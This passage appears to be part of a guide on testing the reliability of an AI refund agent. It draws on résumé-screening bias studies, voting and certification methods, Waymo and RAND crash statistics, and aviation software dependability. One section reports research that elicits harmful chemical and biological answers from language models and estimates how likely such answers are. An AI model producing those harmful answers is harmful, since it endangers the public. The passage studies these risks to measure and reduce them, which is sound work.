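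Rewording résumés can change many of a model's hiring decisions. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote several versions of each invented candidate's résumé, with the same evidence of competence but different wording, structure and polish. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the tested models at picking the stronger of two candidates, yet the change of presentation reversed 29.6% of its choices and 41.4% of Mistral-7B's. The order of the résumés can also matter, as all four models in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) picked the stronger candidate significantly more often when that candidate's résumé came second.

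In a loan example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model approves an application in flawless English and rejects another with the same financial details but frequent grammatical errors. A single pair like this can't show whether the grammar or chance caused the different decisions. The retailer should run each wording several times and check whether decisions differ more between wordings than between runs of the same wording.

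A consistency test also has to define what counts as the same decision, because two approvals for different amounts aren't equal treatment. The amount is often harder to get right than the decision to pay. *InsClaimBench* (2026) found this for insurance claims, where six models were right about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but right about both the decision and the amount in only 48% to 73%.

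### What majority voting repairs

If the agent is erratic, the retailer can run it three times on each request and act on the majority decision. When each run is wrong with probability $p$, the majority of three is wrong with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. This reduces errors if $p$ is below one half and increases them if it is above.

| Agent | Failure rate with one run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
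|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: always fails on 10% of tasks | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Agent B: 10% chance of failure on every task | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 60% chance of failure on one task in six, none on the rest | 10% | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Real agents can be closer to Agent A. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching several documents. Voting among three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points, whereas earlier work on models that answer in one step found gains of 5 to 17 points. An agent that makes a wrong move early tends to reach the same wrong answer each time.

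Disagreement was more useful as a warning. For three of the four models, answers were right 87% to 88% of the time when all three runs agreed, 6 to 14 points better than a single run on all the questions. This gain came entirely from leaving out the 38% to 46% of questions on which the runs disagreed, which were harder. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was only about one point. Disagreement also predicted failure better than the model's stated confidence.

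The retailer could likewise send a request to a clerk whenever three runs do not all agree. With Agent B, 27% of requests would go to the clerk, and only 0.14% of the remaining decisions would be wrong. With Agent A, no requests would go to the clerk, and 10% of decisions would still be wrong. The trial runs must not make payments, or the customer might receive three refunds.

### Certifying the most common answer

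With only three or five votes, the wrong answer may win by chance. *CITE*, a method by Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), keeps running the model until the evidence shows that one answer is the most common. It uses the same kind of betting as the anytime-valid tests of failure rates, so the user can check the evidence after every run.

With only two possible decisions, the idea is simple. The retailer names "approve" in advance and bets half its money on it each time, against the claim that the agent approves at most half the time. Every approval multiplies the money by 1.5 and every refusal by 0.5. After nine approvals and one refusal, one unit has grown to

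$$1.5^9\times0.5=19.2,$$

just short of the 20 units needed for 95% confidence. One more approval is enough.

Language models can also give answers that nobody listed beforehand, so *CITE* makes two checks. It bets on the named answer against its closest rival so far, and it requires a lower bound on the named answer's probability to exceed an upper bound on the probability of any answer not yet seen. It splits the permitted 5% risk equally among the bet and the two bounds, so the bet has to reach 60 units instead of 20.

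Ota and colleagues tested *CITE* on emergency-room cases with Qwen3-30B. It certified the most common answer at least 98% of the time, after about 12 runs on average. A simpler method with a fixed number of runs certified it only 11% of the time, even with 256 runs or more. The user has to choose which answer to certify before these runs start, for example from a separate pilot. Using the same runs to pick the leading answer and certify it would break the guarantee.

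The certificate doesn't show that the answer is right, as Ota and colleagues stress, or that the next run will repeat it. A decision that the agent reaches 60% of the time can be certified after enough runs, but two customers who each get a single run would receive the same decision only 52% of the time.

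## Evidence from deployed systems: test miles and robotaxi crashes

A deployed system's record is further evidence of how often it fails. Self-driving cars have a large and much-disputed record. In 2016, researchers calculated that a test fleet would need centuries to show that it caused somewhat fewer deaths than human drivers. Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. The two results are compatible, for reasons that also matter for software agents.

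### Three questions about test miles

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), used American drivers as its benchmark. Their 2013 rates were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Human drivers would cause about one injury and 0.01 deaths over that distance, so the test cars' record showed little about their injury or death rates.

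Kalra and Paddock first asked how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If each mile counts as a run, the zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so *Driving to Safety* also calculates how many miles of driving are needed to estimate their death rate to within 20%. A count of $x$ deaths has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt x$, so a 95% interval has a relative margin of $1.96/\sqrt x$. A margin of 0.2 requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

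Their last question was how far the cars must drive to show that they are safer than people, if they really cause 20% fewer deaths. With $\lambda_0$ for the human rate and $\lambda_1$ for the cars' rate, the formula is

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2.$$

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The test would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

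| What the cars have to show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't show before release that self-driving cars are safe in terms of deaths and injuries. They add that their figures are optimistic because they treat the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

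*Driving to Safety* recommends supplementing test miles with other evidence, such as simulation, staged traffic scenarios and mathematical modelling. It also proposes pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. Even with these measures, it expects some uncertainty about safety to remain when self-driving cars go on sale.

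### Waymo's record

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. They had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. In September the company extended the analysis to 271.3 million miles, driven by the end of June. The published percentages and differences imply these numbers of crashes:

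| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

All of these count crashes whoever was at fault. The most impressive percentage rests on only three crashes, so it is the least precise. If crashes happen independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution,

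$$P(X=x)=\frac{e^{-m}m^x}{x!},$$

where $m$ is the expected number, equal to the rate times the distance. This is the binomial distribution for a very large number of runs with a very small chance of failure in each. Three crashes are compatible, at the two-sided 95% level, with any expected number from 0.6 to 8.8. Against a benchmark of 58, the true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

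Waymo identifies serious cases from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

An earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Insurance claims were also less frequent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, reductions of 88% and 92%.

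The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study not yet peer-reviewed. In about 50 million miles of Waymo driving, it counted 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

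### Why both can be right

RAND's conclusion was about testing before release, but Waymo drove these miles after removing the human driver. Waymo now covers more than 4 million miles a week, about ten times as many as RAND's imaginary fleet. Even at that rate, it would need more than 50 years to drive 11 billion miles.

The improvement is also much larger than the 20% in RAND's example, and a large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate. RAND's formula underestimates the miles needed for an 80% cut in injuries, however. It gives 2.5 million, compared with 161 million for a 20% cut, but even cars that caused no injuries would need 3.9 million. The formula assumes that the injury count is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation here because cars this safe would average only 0.4 injuries in 2.5 million miles.

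The exact calculation uses the Poisson distribution. For each number of injuries allowed, it finds the distance at which cars no safer than people would have so few injuries only 5% of the time:

| Events allowed | Miles, for injuries | Miles, for deaths | Chance that cars with 80% fewer events pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 million | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 6.2 million | 435 million | 75% |
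| 2 | 8.2 million | 578 million | 87% |

To have at least 80% power, the test needs about 8 million miles of driving and allows up to two injuries. In practice it would need somewhat more miles, because one crash can injure several people, so injuries are not independent. Counting crashes instead of injuries, as Waymo does, avoids this problem.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths statistically, and it doesn't publish a comparison. At RAND's rate, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles and 3.0 in 271 million. Even a fleet with no deaths in 271 million miles would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level, because cars as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5.2% chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, but three crashes are too few to show that deaths have fallen as much as serious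 injuries.

Waymo has tried another of RAND's remedies by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulation models other road users.

### What counts as a crash

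Companies have to report crashes of self-driving cars to the federal road safety agency, and until 2025 they had to report almost any contact. Human drivers report far less, so Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They thought a reasonable person would certainly or possibly have called in only 22% of cases.

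The result depends heavily on the grader's judgement of which crashes to count. The study counted 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes in the sample. Counting all 372 would have put Waymo's crash rate 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the study classed as clearly reportable would have put the rate 88% below. The full count is certainly unfair to Waymo, because human drivers don't report scratches.

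The companies also write the descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to judge similar reports from their text alone. The model dismissed 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed, because the descriptions didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that mistake by counting every crash whose report recorded an airbag deployment.

Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, its reported 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74%. The reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is also 82%, with no such adjustment.

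A crash is also less likely to injure someone when the car is empty, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS count had nobody inside. Jang calculates that 28% of crashes with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 44% when the car had passengers and 66% for human drivers. Empty cars would then explain about 42% of the difference in injury rates between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

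### Which drivers and which roads

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo defends including them because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. Teoh and colleagues consider that a legitimate aim, but point out that having fewer crashes than the average driver doesn't make a car "safe". A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would need a stricter benchmark.

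Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The insurance study tested this by also comparing Waymo with recent cars, and found reductions of 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, only slightly smaller than against all cars. This is good evidence against the objection, but it rests on eleven insurance claims.

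The estimated crash rate for human drivers depends heavily on how a study weights locations and counts crashes. In San Francisco, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study uses police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's count and 0.31 by the IIHS study's. Even when Waymo's higher rate (0.67) is compared with the lower human rate (1.27), Waymo's is 47% lower, although this comparison mixes two definitions of an injury crash.

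Neither analysis covers freeways. About half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues couldn't correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Waymo acknowledges that the cities where it currently operates get little or no snow. Its record therefore provides little evidence of how safely it drives on fast roads or in winter weather.

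According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a disputed report by researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans used a different benchmark, New York City's ride-hail drivers, and put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times theirs. A single incident made up a third of the evidence, which implies three crashes. With so few, the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 4.4 times the benchmark, even if the benchmark is exact. The data therefore can't show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than professional drivers.

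The evidence also has a selection problem, because Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for a comparison. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that might have warranted a police report, but nobody outside the company can calculate a rate without its mileage. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but this doesn't show that self-driving cars in general are safer. Zipper, who writes about transport for Bloomberg, argued in January 2026 that *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, and that is still true of the industry as a whole.

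### Many versions in one total

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software versions. In an insurance paper, Jang treats each release as an abrupt change in risk and proposes a model that estimates separate effects for cities, versions and their combinations. Dividing the miles this way leaves little data for each estimate.

If a new release were only as good as a human driver, it would have about 0.8 serious crashes in a week of 4 million miles. Adding one crash to Waymo's total would lower the reported reduction only from 95% to 93%, so it would be very hard to tell from the overall figure that the new release was worse.

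The new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show on its own record that it has fewer of them than human drivers. That would take the whole fleet three and a half weeks. To show the same for deaths, it would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 69 weeks.

Waymo combines data from different versions because dividing it by version would reduce statistical power. It notes that researchers also combine data on emergency braking systems from different manufacturers. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the company's overall effect on road safety. To approve a new release, Waymo relies on a separate safety review that includes tests of that version.

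New cities raise the same problem. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles, while human drivers would be expected to have 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. The reductions in crashes that set off an airbag or caused an injury were statistically significant, because human drivers have those crashes much more often than serious ones.

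### Unseen failures of software agents

The retailer doesn't have RAND's problem of needing too many test miles, because it can run many copies of its refund agent at once. A shop with 10,000 requests a day makes 299 decisions in about 43 minutes. But a clerk needs 25 hours to check whether those decisions were right, so checking limits how much the retailer can test.

A car crash usually leaves damage that someone notices. A wrong refund decision may leave no trace. Customers who are wrongly refused sometimes complain, but those who get money they weren't owed have no reason to. If people notice and report a share $r$ of the failures, then $n$ decisions without a reported failure give a 95% upper bound of about

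$$p_U\approx\frac{3}{rn}.$$

With $r$ = 100%, three days (30,000 decisions) without a complaint would put the failure rate below 0.01%. With $r$ = 10%, the bound is 0.1%. For wrongful approvals, $r$ may be close to zero, and then even a long period without complaints is almost no evidence that failures are rare.

A fall in complaints is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the complaint form may have become harder to find. IIHS president David Harkey raises a similar worry about robotaxis in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). He says current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

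Software agents can change even more often than cars do. If the retailer rewrites the prompt every week, it never collects more than 70,000 decisions from one version, and it grades only a fraction of those. Using results from earlier versions requires an assumption about how much the changes mattered.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a system starts with a small part of the work and gets more as evidence accumulates. Waymo does this with new cities and vehicles. In July 2026, it was preparing to carry only its own employees in driverless cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and was testing a new type of car with a specialist aboard. In Houston, it began carrying people from an interest list in February and opened the service to everyone on 20 August, after more than 100,000 people had ridden in its cars. The announcements don't give a crash rate or mileage required for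 a city to move to the next stage.

For the retailer, the main benefit is that a bad version does less damage before someone notices. Suppose an update makes the agent get 5% of decisions wrong, and the retailer takes six hours to find out. At full traffic, the agent makes 2,500 decisions in that time and gets 125 wrong. If the new version handles only 1% of requests, it gets about one wrong.

A small share of traffic can provide enough evidence. If the agent handles 1% of 10,000 requests a day, it decides 100, about as many as one clerk can check in a day. After eight days the retailer has 800 cases, enough to apply the plan that allows three failures in 773. The agent might then move to 10% of traffic and later to all of it, passing a new test at each stage. As with separate tests for each category, requiring a pass at every stage makes it harder for a good agent to reach full release without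 making it any easier for a bad one. Repeating a failed stage uses up part of the error budget.

The retailer should choose the early requests at random, because employees and volunteers may send easier ones or forgive mistakes that other customers would report. Assigning customers is better than assigning individual requests, since a customer refused by the agent could otherwise resubmit the claim and reach a clerk.

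Random assignment also solves the benchmark problem that makes the robotaxi figures hard to interpret. The agent and the clerks then handle the same mix of requests in the same week, and a grader can check both without knowing who made each decision. If clerks get 1.5% of decisions wrong and the agent 0.75%, grading about 2,400 decisions from each gives an 80% chance of showing that the agent is better. Grading all 4,800 takes 400 hours at five minutes per decision, so the comparison is only worthwhile if the retailer needs to know how the agent compares with its clerks as well as whether it meets the 1% target.

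### Random audits of live decisions

After full release, the retailer can keep measuring the failure rate by having a clerk check a random sample of each day's decisions. The clerk should investigate complaints separately, because adding them to the random sample would make the failure rate look too high.

Suppose the clerk checks 100 random decisions a day for 30 days and finds 20 wrong. The measured failure rate is 0.67%, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.97%, just under the target. The bound assumes that the agent and the mix of requests stayed the same, and that the retailer set the number of days in advance, since it isn't using an anytime-valid bound.

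The audit also shows how many wrong decisions the complaints miss. If customers complained about two of the 20 wrong decisions, the estimate of $r$ is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. That interval is too wide to calculate the failure rate reliably from complaints, but the retailer can still use them as a rough early warning.

A random audit of 1% of decisions will probably miss a rare, serious error. If the agent pays one refund a month into a stranger's account, the audit will catch one of these payments every hundred months on average. To catch such errors, the retailer needs to check every payment automatically, for instance by confirming that the account belongs to the customer who placed the order.

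## Failure rates too low for testing alone

Some mistakes are so serious that a failure rate of 1% is far too high. Suppose the retailer will accept at most one refund in a million going into a stranger's account. By the rule of three, it would need about 3 million correct payments in a row to show this with 95% confidence. Checking them at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 clerks. Aircraft systems have to fail far less often than that, and two papers from 1993 argue that no feasible amount of testing can show that their software is that reliable.

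### One failure in a billion hours

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. If 1,000 aircraft each fly about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies about 100 million hours. A system that just meets the requirement then has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once across the fleet. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider the requirement unreasonably strict, because each aircraft has many such systems.

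Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A single copy of the system would have to run for about 340,000 years, or 10,000 copies for about 34 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) uses a requirement ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first one failed.

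Tests can sometimes run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure could be expected after 1.3 years of testing. This approach saves no time for flight controls, which already process ten or more inputs a second. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than the run itself, as it does for refunds.

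Repairing every fault that appears doesn't solve the problem either, because engineers tend to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can show that it hasn't.

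The aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical limit on software errors because their drafters didn't trust any available method of estimating them. The guidelines relied on good engineering practice instead.

### What a clean record predicts

Suppose an agent has completed $n$ runs without a failure, and the retailer had no idea beforehand how good it was. A uniform prior treats every failure rate $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies it by $(1-p)^n$, the probability of the clean record, which gives the density $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. The chance that the next $m$ runs are also clean is then

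$$\int_0^1(1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

For $m=n$ this is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or just over one half. After 299 correct refund decisions, the retailer has a 50.1% chance that the next 299 are all correct and a 2.9% chance of getting through a day of 10,000 requests without a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for running time. A system must already have run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of running for another billion without one.

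They admit that a uniform prior is unrealistic, but a better prior helps only if it is very strong. In one of their examples, a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million hours without one. Under one prior that gives this result, the assessor would have had to put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

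Some complex products have excellent reliability records. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But that evidence came from many switches in use, so it wasn't available when the decision to install them was made.

### How much prior evidence can save

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, but not enough to specify a full prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$". Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the lowest confidence, after testing, in the claim the assessor wants to make.

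If the claim is that the failure rate is at most $p$, and no run fails, the worst prior has just two possible rates. It puts the 90%, or in general a probability $\theta$, at exactly $\varepsilon$, the worst rate the statement allows. It puts the rest just above $p$, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as possible. After $n$ clean runs, the probability that the claim is true is therefore at least

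$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. The claim is that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, and $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of the human rate. For the refund agent, $p$ can be the 1% target and $\varepsilon$ a tenth of it. The formula gives these amounts of failure-free testing for a 95% probability:

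| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$ | Miles without a death | Refund cases without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 569 |
| 50% | 273 million | 326 |
| 90% | 69 million | 83 |
| Zero-failure test, with no prior | 275 million | 299 |

Strong prior confidence reduces the testing required by almost three quarters. With 50% prior confidence, the method saves almost no testing for cars and requires extra cases for the retailer. No amount of testing without failures can support a claim that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$, because the prior statement allows the true rate to be exactly $\varepsilon$.

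Justifying the 90% is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car could have a simple safety system, separate from its machine learning, that stops the car and that engineers could verify by conventional methods. A supplier's good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten earlier agents from one supplier all met their targets, the same uniform prior gives the eleventh an 11/12 (92%) chance of meeting its own, and only if it resembles the others.

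Failures greatly increase the number of miles this method requires. With 43 deaths, the cars would need to have driven 79 billion miles to support the claim that their death rate is 20% below the human one, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. The statement "at most $\varepsilon$" allows rates so low that 43 deaths would be practically impossible. Under the most pessimistic prior, the deaths are therefore strong evidence that the car missed its goal.

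Updates require more driving too. Suppose the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the engineers are 99% sure that the second is no worse. The second version still needs to drive 19 million miles. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version drove. The 90% confidence applied to the first version, and only part of it carries over to the second when there is a 20% doubt about the update.

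### Two checks instead of one

The retailer can also put automatic checks between the agent and the bank. If two checks each miss 1% of misdirected payments, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that both miss only 0.01%. That is right only if their misses are independent. With a correlation of $\rho$ between them, both miss

$$0.01^2+\rho\times0.01\times0.99$$

of the bad payments. A correlation of just 0.1 raises this to 0.11%, eleven times as many.

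Two checks can miss the same payments even if the checks have nothing in common. Suppose nine tenths of misdirected payments are easy to catch, and each check independently misses 10% of the remaining tenth. Each check misses 1% overall, so if difficulty didn't vary, both would miss the same payment 0.01% of the time. They actually both miss 0.1%, because a payment that gets past the first check is probably a hard one. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason why programs written separately for the same task fail together.

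In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, according to Butler and Finelli. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level. Other experiments had similar results, though Littlewood and Strigini note that using several versions still improved reliability.

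Language models can share weaknesses too. All four models in the résumé study described earlier favoured the résumé that came second, so if one model checked another's choices, it would tend to err on the same pairs. Using a model from a different company doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

A long test without joint failures also cannot establish that two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure.

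The retailer can avoid the assumption by measuring the checks on the agent's own kind of mistake:

$$P(\text{wrong payment})=P(\text{agent errs})\times P(\text{checks miss}\mid\text{agent errs}).$$

If each factor is below one in 1,000, the product is below one in a million. If each test gets half of the 5% error probability, the agent must handle about 3,700 ordinary requests without an error, and the checks must catch all of another 3,700 misdirected payments. The retailer therefore needs about 7,400 cases instead of 3 million. However, the misdirected payments must resemble the ones the agent would really make, and an agent that rarely errs makes few mistakes to copy.

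*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a system's architecture can allow a simple formula for limiting the estimated chance of failure. For instance, a check that compares the account number with the one on the order may be simple enough to contain no faults. If the retailer is 99% sure of that, and the agent errs once in 1,000 payments, the chance of a wrong payment is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This multiplication is safer than the earlier one because whether the check contains a fault doesn't depend on which request arrives.

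A system can also be designed so that no single program has to be nearly perfect. British guidelines for nuclear power, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't yet occurred. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour, whereas a test usually records only whether an output was bad. Even if every recorded output is harmless, this probability will be higher for some requests than others, and the highest values show how close the model is to failing.

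The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest score among $n$ requests rises roughly linearly with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

Suppose the top 1% of refund requests each have at least a one in a million chance of making the agent pay the wrong account, and the top 0.1% each have at least a one in 10,000 chance. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a 0.2% chance of causing the mistake, and the worst of 100,000 a 1.7% chance.

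For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were to give a particular harmful answer to each request. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

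These results are useful for deciding whether a problem needs attention before release, but a tenfold error is too large for checking a strict limit. The line depends on only ten requests, so another sample can give a different forecast. The longest extrapolation tested was a factor of 1,000, and the requests in deployment always came from the same population as those in the test. That would no longer hold if customers learned how to deceive the agent.

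Elicitation probabilities are also expensive to measure for a whole agent. A hundred runs per request can't distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of runs. The researchers change the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight the answers to correct for the change. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies generally don't provide for closed models.

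Their tests also show how much a single run can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once at temperature 0. When each was tried 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

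### Near misses and simulation

If the agent selects the wrong account but a check stops the payment, the retailer has had a near miss. Near misses are more common than failures, so the retailer can count them sooner. To turn the count into a failure rate, it also has to know what share of near misses become failures and whether that share stays the same.

Suppose a new version of the agent has half as many near misses, but each is three times as likely to get past the check. The number of wrong payments then rises by half, even though the near-miss figures look better. The retailer should therefore measure the share of near misses that get past the check again after every major change.

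The same question arises with self-driving cars. Companies testing them count disengagements, the times a human driver takes over because something seems wrong. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) modelled the trend in disengagements over 51 months of Waymo's tests. In their longer study, they conclude that such forecasts are valuable for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions. A driver may take over many times when no crash would have followed, and may miss the situation that leads to one.

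For a simulation, the retailer should first compare how often each kind of common failure occurs in simulated and real requests. Agreement there supports using the simulation for rare failures but doesn't prove that it gets them right. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way to include the doubt, which is to assume that the system fails whenever a modelling assumption is false:

$$P(\text{failure})\le P(\text{failure}\mid\text{simulation is realistic})+P(\text{simulation is unrealistic}).$$

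If the retailer has a 1% doubt about the simulation, this limit stays above 1% even after a billion simulated runs without a failure.

### How reliably public tests measure agents

The best-known measurements of agents concern much higher failure rates. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, before an agent's chance of success drops to a given level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives these horizons at 50% and 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% but only about 3 hours at 80%. Even the 80% level allows a failure rate of 20%, which is 20 times the refund target and 200,000 times the limit for payments to strangers.

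METR doesn't publish a time horizon at 99% reliability. It says this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The current test set is also too small. METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, which implies around 170 tasks. If an agent passed them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for new tasks would still be about 1.8%.

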